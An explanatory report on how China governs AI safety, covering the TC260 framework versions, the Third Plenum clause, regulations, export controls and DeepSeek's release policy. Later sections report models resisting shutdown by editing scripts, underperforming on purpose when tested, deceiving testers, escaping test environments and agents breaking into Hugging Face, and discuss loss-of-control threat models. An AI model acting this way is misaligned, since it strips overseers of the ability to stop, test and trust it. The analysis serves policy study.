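# How China presents its domestic AI safety governance framework and safety supervision system abroad

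## Which documents and bodies are involved?

Chinese authorities have written a good deal about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2023. Regulators and standards bodies write for Chinese companies and officials, while leaders, diplomats and economic planners write for other governments, usually announcing their proposals at the United Nations or at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July. Chinese officials and state media also present the domestic work as an approach other countries might follow.

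The best-known domestic text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalog of AI risks and countermeasures. A standards committee, TC260, has issued a new version every September since 2024. Although it is a cybersecurity document, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that future systems might copy themselves, gather resources and end up "attempting to seize control from humans."

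A government that believed this would have good reason to want other governments to act on it too, since an engineered pathogen can spread across borders. At first glance, China does not press them hard to do so. In July 2026 its economic planning agency published a plan for international AI cooperation, which appears in full in *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026), a report by the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The paragraph on safety covers cyber threats, misuse and transparency. The plan does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, although it lists "controllable" among its ethical principles. One plan from one agency is limited evidence, and interpreting such an omission requires knowing who wrote each text and how much weight that kind of text carries in China.

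### Who writes what

The Communist Party sits above the Chinese state. Its Central Committee, with roughly 200 full members, meets in plenums. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the Third Plenum as a once-every-five-years gathering that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy. The July 2024 blueprint calls for an AI safety supervision system. Between plenums, the Politburo, about two dozen of the most senior members, sets the direction. Xi Jinping heads the Party as General Secretary and the state as President. He takes part in AI diplomacy personally: he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, and he spoke at the opening of WAIC in 2026, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026).

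The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is mainly responsible for regulation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is one office with two names, one for the state and one for the Party. Either name is correct, but the use of both can confuse outsiders. For example, the state news agency's notice on the third version of the framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), credits a data and technology support center of the CAC as one of the drafters. Three days later, a state television report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央视新闻, 2026), placed the same center under the Party's cyberspace office.

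TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the CAC guides its work on the framework, and many others help write it. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center, organized the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official notice translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the framework's acknowledgments. The framework is probably closer to what China's AI policy experts could agree on, with the regulator involved, than to a statement by the leadership.

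Texts aimed at foreign audiences mostly come from other bodies. The Foreign Ministry negotiates and signs agreements. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who also sits on the Politburo, signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, as Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a planning agency that mainly handles the domestic economy, issued the July 2026 plan jointly with other departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Other ministries are occasionally involved. In 2023, a vice minister of science and technology attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain.

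In 2025, Geopolitechs expected this split to harden, with the CAC keeping to its domestic system and the new organization, WAICO, representing China and its allies abroad. It also expected WAICO to displace the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

The framework also has an international role, though. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and addressed it to governments and international organizations as well as companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names WAICO as a platform for cooperation, and the committee also publishes the framework in English. Sheehan and Singer considered the evidence of this kind available in 2025 and still judged version 2.0 mainly domestic. It was released during China's own cybersecurity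 week, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards. They think the framework lets China lead by example abroad without laying the groundwork for any specific agreement. The timing is decent evidence for their view, especially since China brought a different AI proposal to the UN that month, about spreading the use of AI.

### What each kind of text binds anyone to do

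| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Party members and bodies, who must carry it out. Companies have no legal duty until the state makes rules. |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Everyone within its scope, with penalties. |
| Regulation | State Council, or a regulator such as the CAC | Measures on human-like AI services, 2026 | The companies and agencies it covers, with penalties. |
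| Standard | State standards authorities, often from TC260 drafts | Labeling of AI-generated content | Everyone it covers if mandatory. If only recommended, nobody, unless a rule or contract invokes it. |
| Non-binding framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody. |
| Diplomatic initiative | Xi, the Foreign Ministry, the NDRC | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Nobody, in China or abroad. |

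A Party decision has more political weight than any other text in the table, though its legal force is among the weakest. An official who ignores it risks their career, but a company cannot break it until someone turns it into rules. Some texts don't fit well in any row. For example, the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", a drive to spread AI through the economy, instruct ministries and local governments but are not a regulation. They date from August 2025, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) by CAICT, a government research institute.

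The CAC's regulations are binding on companies, but they have mostly concerned dangers other than weapons and runaway AI. The detailed warnings about those two are in a text that is not binding, even within China. The CAC's early AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required providers to carry out "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan notes that the aim was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on people's economic and social rights. As of October 2025, Sheehan and Singer still saw control of political content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly industry bulletin, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

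Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar who discussed version 3.0 on state television in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260 also turns parts of the framework into standards over time. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft map of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some of those, on labeling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect the Chinese one to turn into binding rules much faster. TC260 also issues less formal practice guides, which its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) describes as technical documents related to standards that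 offer practical guidance.

Diplomatic initiatives have no comparable way to become binding. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at the British summit in 2023, but Sheehan points out that it put no new requirements on its signatories. The WAICO agreement, however, is a treaty and can bind the states that join.

An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits version 3.0 of the framework to "the Chinese government" in a sentence that doesn't mention TC260. This makes the committee's guidance sound like state policy, which can easily confuse a foreign reader.

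### Frontier risk, loss of control and anquan

Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, through misuse or loss of control. Examples of misuse are a terrorist group getting a model's help with a biological weapon and a criminal using a model to attack a power grid. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses similar categories. The term excludes biased outputs, deepfakes and lost jobs, however serious. Version 2.0 of China's framework covers nearly thirty risks, most of which are not frontier risks.

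Loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, settled on nearly the same meaning in September 2026. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." The panel was examining how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said the case combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: the AI had a goal its developers did not intend, it was able to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so.

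TC260 has used "loss of control" more loosely. In the English text of version 1.0 of its framework, the phrase covers ordinary breakdowns of AI in areas like transport or finance, after improper use or an outside attack. Version 2.0 has an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, which is about dangerous knowledge spreading to terrorists. Readers who find the phrase in a Chinese document therefore need to check what is escaping control and whose control it is escaping.

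*Anquan* is even more ambiguous. It means both "safety", roughly keeping a system from doing harm, and "security", roughly protecting a system or a country from its enemies. Sheehan notes that in Chinese discussions of AI it can cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the policing of political content. "Controllable" is ambiguous too. He thinks that when senior leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context pointed more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to whether the systems were safe.

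One of the eight actions in the NDRC's plan is about *anquan zhili*, and the choice of English translation changes how it reads. TC260 uses "safety governance" in the title of its framework, but Xinhua wrote "AI security and governance" in its English report on the plan. TC260's version suggests that countries should work together to keep AI from causing harm, while Xinhua's sounds like defense against hackers and hostile states, with governance as a separate matter. The Chinese paragraph gives both readings some support, since it covers information on cyber threats as well as the misuse of AI, but the word "safety" never appears in the English report. An industry alliance avoided the choice in July 2025 by using both words. Its commitments, reproduced in 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, have one *anquan* in the Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in the English one.

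### Timeline, October 2023 to September 2026

- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping (diplomatic)
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration, with China among the signatories (diplomatic)
- July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (diplomatic)
- July 2024: Third Plenum decision, Central Committee (domestic)
- 9 September 2024: framework 1.0, TC260 (domestic)
- September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, Foreign Ministry (diplomatic)
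- December 2024: AI safety commitments, Chinese industry alliance (domestic)
- January 2025: draft AI Safety Standards System, TC260 (domestic)
- July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO (diplomatic)
- July 2025: expanded industry commitments, launched at WAIC (domestic companies, foreign audience)
- August 2025: AI Plus opinions, State Council (domestic)
- 15 September 2025: framework 2.0, TC260 and CNCERT (domestic)
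- September 2025: AI+ International Cooperation Initiative (diplomatic)
- October 2025: amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, National People's Congress Standing Committee (domestic)
- January 2026: draft practice guide on safety in AI applications, TC260 (domestic)
- Mid-July 2026: interim measures on human-like AI services take effect (domestic)
- 16 July 2026: WAICO agreement, 29 founding members (diplomatic)
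- 17 July 2026: Xi Jinping's speech at the opening of WAIC (diplomatic)
- 17 July 2026: AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, NDRC and other departments (diplomatic)
- 14 September 2026: framework 3.0, TC260 (domestic)

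## What did the Third Plenum call for, and how much of it exists?

In July 2024, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC) addressed AI safety in half a sentence. The full sentence reads: 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。 The official English text, the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), says the Party will "strengthen the cybersecurity system" and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial ..."

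*Anquan* occurs twice in that sentence. The official translators chose "security" for networks and "safety" for AI. Just before it, in a passage on biology, they used both words, writing "biosafety and biosecurity". China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, wrote "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in 2024. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) uses "security", and "AI security supervision system" would also be a correct translation. "Regulator" is the riskiest of these choices because an English reader may expect a new agency. The Chinese term doesn't imply one, since *zhidu* means a set of rules and institutions, and *jianguan* covers both supervising and regulating. The official plural, "oversight systems", is probably closest to what has happened since, because several bodies have each added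 parts.

The sentence is in the chapter on national security, at the end of an item on public security. The item first covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological risks. These hazards can hurt many people at once, and the Chinese state handles them with inspections, monitoring and emergency plans. Generative AI appears separately, in an item on governing cyberspace that also covers online public opinion. The Party therefore seems to treat managing what chatbots tell people as a separate job from protecting the public from dangerous AI. That is the best textual reason to think *anquan* means more than censorship here, but it isn't conclusive, because the other half of the sentence is about cybersecurity and neither item mentions weapons or loss of control.

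*Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's guide to the decision for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found only four mentions of AI in about 50 pages. One lists AI among the strategic industries that deserve more support, and another is about platforms for international cooperation. Sheehan, whom the guide quotes, still called the safety clause the clearest sign up to then that concern about AI safety had reached the Party's top leaders and that they meant to act on it. A few words in a Third Plenum decision can set ministries to work without settling which dangers come first.

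The idea may have come from China's diplomacy. China Media Project traces it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced nine months before the plenum. If so, China recommended something similar to other countries before the Party ordered it at home.

### How the Party explained it, and by when

Party publishers followed the decision with books to help officials understand it. Interpret: China has partially translated one of them as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and one under its Organization Department, compiled the book jointly. A typical entry takes a line from the decision, gives several reasons for it and lists steps for carrying it out. The Economist reported in August 2024 that a study guide for cadres said growth should not come at the expense of safety, AI must stay controllable,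 and regulation should come before harm occurs. This is much stronger than the clause itself, but a study guide teaches officials how to think about a policy and does not bind companies.

Scholars at state institutions have given the clause a more economic reading. Zhang and Li, who work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, call the supervision system both a necessary response to AI risk and a way to remove institutional constraints and allow new economic growth. They want government to lead, with help from markets and communities. An official who accepts their reading could support the system without worrying much about extreme risks.

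The Central Committee set a deadline of 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for all the reforms in the decision. A system that is still unfinished in 2026 has therefore not missed the deadline.

### What exists so far

| Measure | Status | Binding? | Does it cover frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Yes, for services to the public | Barely. Mostly content, data and personal rights |
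| TC260 plan for AI safety standards | Draft, January 2025 | No | Only through the framework it carries out |
| National emergency plan | Revised early 2025 | On governments | AI in general |
| TC260 emergency-response guide | September 2025 | No | Mostly ordinary incidents at AI services |
| TC260 risk-grading standard | Work began September 2025 | Depends on its final form | It could |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but its tasks fall on the state | Not by name |
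| 15th Five-Year Plan | 2026 to 2030 | On officials | AI as a national security field |
| Measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Yes | No. Mostly companion apps and minors |
| Export controls on AI | Draft, October 2026 | Once adopted | Indirectly |

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking legal text on the list. Under its AI clause, the state supports AI research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision (*anquan jianguan*, the plenum's term). These are all tasks for the state, so a company that trains a dangerous model doesn't break the clause, although the rest of the law, on networks and data, still applies to it. The clause gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later, which may turn out to be its main use.

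*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026) is David Cowhig's translation of an article from Guangming Daily, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals, in which a professor treats sound AI development as a matter for cybersecurity law. Qiushi, the Party's ideological journal, reprinted the article. So in 2026 the Party press was treating AI safety as part of cybersecurity, as the plenum had. This makes practical sense because cybersecurity already had a regulator, a standards committee and legal powers. One drawback is that cybersecurity specialists will tend to look for hacking and data leaks rather than other risks from AI.

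The planning documents are broader and vaguer. The Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan list AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. The national emergency plan lists AI among the risks governments should prepare for. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi asked for early warning and emergency response. Officials have to take all of this seriously, but none of it specifies what developers should test or at what point they should stop.

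TC260 has come closer to practical instructions. Its emergency-response guide explains how providers of generative AI services should prepare for, grade and respond to incidents. But a company running a public chatbot will mostly face leaks, attacks and illegal content, and a model that resists being shut down would need a different plan. The grading standard could matter more, because regulators need a way to decide which models deserve stricter treatment. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 of the framework as a roadmap for such standards that puts more emphasis than before on loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

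China's most recently completed binding rule, on human-like AI, is much narrower. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, after a draft the previous December. The final version narrowed several provisions and tightened the protection of children. Four months from draft to final rule is very fast by most countries' standards, and it shows that Chinese regulators can bind AI companies quickly once they have picked a problem.

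### Testing before release

The oldest working part of the system predates the plenum. Under the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, a company whose public service can influence opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, in practice before launch. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a way to control the release of a model comparable to Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic. This is true in the sense that China has offices, forms and officials used to telling companies to wait.

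TC260's requirements for these assessments list 31 risks, most of them about illegal or discriminatory content, business secrets, and the rights of individuals. China Media Project describes the committee's instructions for assembling a "clean" training dataset, with sensitive political content removed. In the 2024 version of the requirements, the committee also asked providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for them. A model that refuses every question about Tiananmen could therefore pass even if it answers some alarming questions about pathogens.

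The interim measures also don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally without offering it to the public in China. This leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control, because a very capable model could cause harm while working on the company's own research. The exemption doesn't matter for content control, since nobody outside the company sees the output.

State bodies have been widening the tests since. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, reported in 2026 that a major state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to its benchmark. The same issue noted a new AI Safety Working Group at China's primary AI standards body. By July, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen,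 2026), the authorities had also begun to build a state-led benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Those are real faults that users complain about, but they do not involve weapons. A benchmark becomes a safeguard only when a bad score stops a release, and the Chinese rules so far attach that consequence mainly to content.

### Open weights and exports

Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. This makes the decision to release a model unusually important in China, and the state has mostly left that decision to the companies.

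Beijing has good reasons to leave open-weight models alone. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists several: open models bring China goodwill, business for its cloud companies, and attention that helps startups find investors and staff. They also put pressure on American competitors' prices and let companies that are short of chips rely on others for computing power. But Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to signs that Beijing may introduce tiered governance, with stricter treatment for riskier models.

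Some companies have acted without waiting for regulation. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and limits on the hacking ability of Moonshot's model Kimi in October. No regulator has a threshold for dangerous cyber capability against which to judge the limits on Kimi, so Moonshot decides whether they go far enough.

The state's own big step in 2026 was a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, published by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions, with 23 of the 40 entries on AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defense or critical infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech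 exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, adds that the ministries could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number roughly indicates how much the model can learn. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both meet the parameter threshold.

The commerce ministry gave three aims for the controls: strengthening security, preventing misuse, and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". The last aim is remarkable in a trade document, but the design of the controls fits it badly. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply when someone deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreign customers reach it through an API, an online connection to a model that stays on the company's own servers.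 There is a safety case for this distinction, since a company can monitor its API and cut off abusers. But the distinction also protects trade secrets, which is the purpose the analysts in Global Times emphasize when they discuss the outflow of core technologies. The controls would also do nothing about a dangerous model that stays in China, which would be odd if loss of control were the main worry.

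The catalog is still a draft, although EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that advance registration for some transfers has applied since 16 October. The controls would not necessarily end open release, and AI Safety in China described them in late October as "not the end of open weight". Exporters of restricted technologies would need permission, so much will depend on how often the ministries grant it and what they ask about before deciding. The published draft does not require the results of dangerous-capability tests, but if the ministries start asking for them, an export license could become China's first binding check on frontier models.

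### Do companies keep their promises?

Companies have made commitments where binding rules are missing. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set that an industry alliance organized with CAICT, the government research institute. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about risks. The safety network CnAISDA reissued the commitments at WAIC in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the second set put slightly more emphasis on frontier risk and international cooperation, and noted that DeepSeek, then China's most famous AI company, was missing from it.

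A few Chinese companies had also signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers from several countries agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, did better than the companies by publishing its own strategy for reducing frontier risk, together with test results.

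China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes the largest count of what companies publish about safety, by the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. For 31 of them, it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure.

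These figures probably make the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is. They count every release since 2021, including models from before any of these promises and presumably many small ones that nobody would expect to be dangerous. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, and they must have run some because the CAC requires assessments of public services. But these caveats don't easily explain why only nine results appeared by launch day in more than five years, and private tests do little to help a foreign government judge whether the promises mean anything.

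DeepSeek has since changed course. In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for. The evaluators designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek could not veto the findings, and the fee didn't depend on the outcome. However, if "0813" in the model's name is a date, as in earlier DeepSeek names, the assessment appeared more than three months after that version.

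On 3 December DeepSeek went further and published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) names the four dangers it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available elsewhere:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights after the normal safety assessment.
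- **L2:** it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains behind the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. Release requires further analysis, safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** it matches or beats those frontier models. The committee may approve release only if a sufficient margin remains between the leftover risk and the company's red lines.

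DeepSeek will not release a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will also test models intended for open release without the filters used in its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. This is the right test because someone who downloads a model to do harm will be running it without them.

A weakness of the tiers is that they measure how much danger a release adds to what is already available, so the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A model that could help with a biological weapon might be placed in L1 simply because another company had already released a more dangerous one. DeepSeek could fairly argue that holding back a single model protects nobody when an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if every company reasons this way, they can all release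 increasingly dangerous models without any one of them taking an unusual step. The normal safety assessment for L1 might catch this, depending on how strict it is.

The ethics committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu says it is unclear whether companies will keep rules they wrote for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. As of early December 2026, the policy is two days old, so there is no record yet of how DeepSeek follows it.

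### Is it a working system?

One could argue that China already has an AI safety supervision system, given how many bodies work on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, the planning agency, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, and the army among those with a part in governing frontier AI. TC260 has produced three versions of its framework in two years. China has no general AI law like the European Union's, but China Media Project describes this as a deliberate method of "small incisions", in which regulators issue narrow rules and standards and revise them as the technology changes. This method has real advantages for a technology that changes so quickly. Regulators also seem to be shifting their attention. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged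 loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks.

The main problem with this case is that hardly anything in it is both binding and about frontier risk, though almost everything is one or the other. Legal scholars have noticed this gap, and several groups have proposed a comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China reported that leading scholars had highlighted extreme risks in their proposals. It also reported that one group, at Nanjing University, wants a short law of principles, with the specifics left to later regulations. Even if the legislature adopted that version, frontier developers would still be waiting for specific rules.

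Capacity is a second problem. Asia Society finds that the agencies with the authority to act lack the specialized ability to evaluate frontier models. Even CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, wrote in January 2026 that defenses for AI safety were still exploratory, that testing was getting harder, and that traditional management methods suited AI poorly. Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models gives some idea of the risks regulators face. AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that the risk indices had risen severalfold.

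Even binding rules need enforcement. In 2022 the CAC required watermarks on AI-generated video. Nearly two years later, China Media Project found that some major companies were removing them for paying subscribers while the authorities appeared to ignore this. Regulators did return to the problem, and TC260 has since produced the stricter labeling standards now in force. But it is harder to detect that a company has skipped testing a model for biological weapons risks than to notice a missing watermark, which anyone watching the video can see. Nobody outside the company would know about the skipped test unless a regulator asked for the results and had staff who could understand them.

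On balance, China has a working system for supervising AI services that the public uses, and the beginnings of one for frontier models. Asia Society says that the United States also has no single institution clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that its cyber-focused testing process, begun under a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary and incomplete. Unlike the United States, China has the means to make frontier tests compulsory quite quickly, if its leaders decide to.

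### What China can offer other countries

Chinese officials can truthfully tell other governments that China has run a system for registering and assessing public AI services since 2023, at a scale few countries could match. They can also show them how to write narrow rules quickly, label synthetic content, and protect children from companion apps. A country with no AI laboratories of its own may find this more useful than a plan for superintelligence. But it would have to replace much of the tests' content, because a list of topics that are politically sensitive in China is of little use in Kenya or Brazil unless the government there wants a similar list.

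They can also offer the framework as a list of dangers and the DeepSeek evaluation as an example of outside testing on reasonable terms. They can't yet offer a tested method for supervising frontier models, because China hasn't shown that it has one. This matters most to countries that download Chinese models. The assessments and filings apply to services for the public in China, and the filters stay on the company's servers, so a hospital or ministry abroad that runs the open weights does so without that supervision.

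## What do the three versions of the framework say about frontier risk?

TC260 gave all three versions of the framework the same structure. Each starts with principles, followed by risks, technical countermeasures, wider governance measures, and guidelines for the people who build and use AI. The framework aims to pair every risk with something that would reduce it, so a reader who finds an alarming sentence about AI can look up what TC260 wants done about it.

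The framework now sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the AI itself, such as invented answers or poisoned training data. Application risks come from its use, as when a criminal gets a model to write malicious code. Secondary risks are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs or pressure on electricity supplies. Version 1.0 had no secondary class, although Geopolitechs says it had all three. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, dates the addition to version 2.0. The official English text of version 3.0 translates the Chinese name for the class, *yansheng*, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

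TC260 also organized the version 1.0 guidelines by audience, with separate advice for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Since version 2.0, it has organized them by stage of an AI system's life, from research to deployment, operation and everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the 2.0 guidelines, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities and keeping logs. It compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The manual comparison fits the advice on running an ordinary chatbot, but the advice on frontier risk is much less detailed.

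### Following one risk to its countermeasure

TC260 listed loss of control last among the risks in version 1.0, in a group called "ethical risks" that also covers discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The entry, on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", warns that systems might copy themselves, try to seize control and become self-aware.

A table at the back of the document pairs this entry with countermeasure 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and services that affect public health and safety should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table also lists the same five governance measures for every application risk, from cyberattacks to discrimination: graded management, traceability, training for specialists, public education alongside industry self-regulation, and international cooperation.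 In the guidelines, TC260 asks users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident.

This would help a hospital whose diagnostic system breaks down. It would do much less against an AI trying to seize control, and that AI might well be running at the company that built it. TC260's 2024 guidelines for developers recommend regular testing, but they don't mention testing whether a model can copy itself or gather resources.

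Version 2.0 adds more direct safeguards. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage that proposes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably stop an AI system automatically when its behavior crosses some limit, while one-click control would let a person stop it by hand. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also calls for a human control system at "critical stages", so that people keep "the final decision-making authority".

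A stop button is for halting an AI that is already misbehaving, while leaving the final decision to a human is meant to prevent the harmful action. But someone has to work out which stages are critical enough to need that decision, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop checking them.

Preventing loss of control also became one of the framework's principles in version 2.0, according to the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Version 3.0, which came a year later, includes it as principle 1.5. There, TC260 cites agents slipping out of control as an example of a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

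Version 3.0 contains some evidence that a stop button may not be enough. In a box on unintended behavior, TC260 cites industry reports that some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. The reports also describe models that recognized they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Other models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name any company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

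A shutdown script is unreliable if the model can edit it. An operator can stop the model more reliably by cutting the power or network connection from outside the system, at least until the model has copied itself elsewhere. TC260 writes more generally that such behavior raises new problems for controlling AI, interrupting it, and getting valid results from safety tests.

The framework has also reclassified this behavior. Version 3.0 lists models that break rules, take permissions without authorization or deceive their testers among the inherent risks, close to hallucinations. It lists full escape from human control as a secondary risk. This improves on calling the whole subject a future ethical risk, because engineers can look for deception and unauthorized access in today's models. Full escape gets much less space. The technical countermeasures for all secondary risks together take up about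 one page of the Chinese text.

### Nine elements compared

The phrases from version 3.0 in this table are translations from the Chinese.

| Element | Version 1.0 (2024) | What later versions add |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | **2.0:** a principle on preventing it. **3.0:** reports of models that deceive testers and resist shutdown |
| Recursive self-improvement | Missing | **2.0:** sudden "leaps" in intelligence are possible. **3.0:** AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend |
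| Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse | AI lowers "the capability requirements for non-experts" | **2.0:** an account of how terrorists could get the knowledge. **3.0:** research on common norms for "catastrophic risks" in general |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | AI will "lower the threshold for cyberattacks" | **3.0:** agents may attack "autonomously", without a malicious user |
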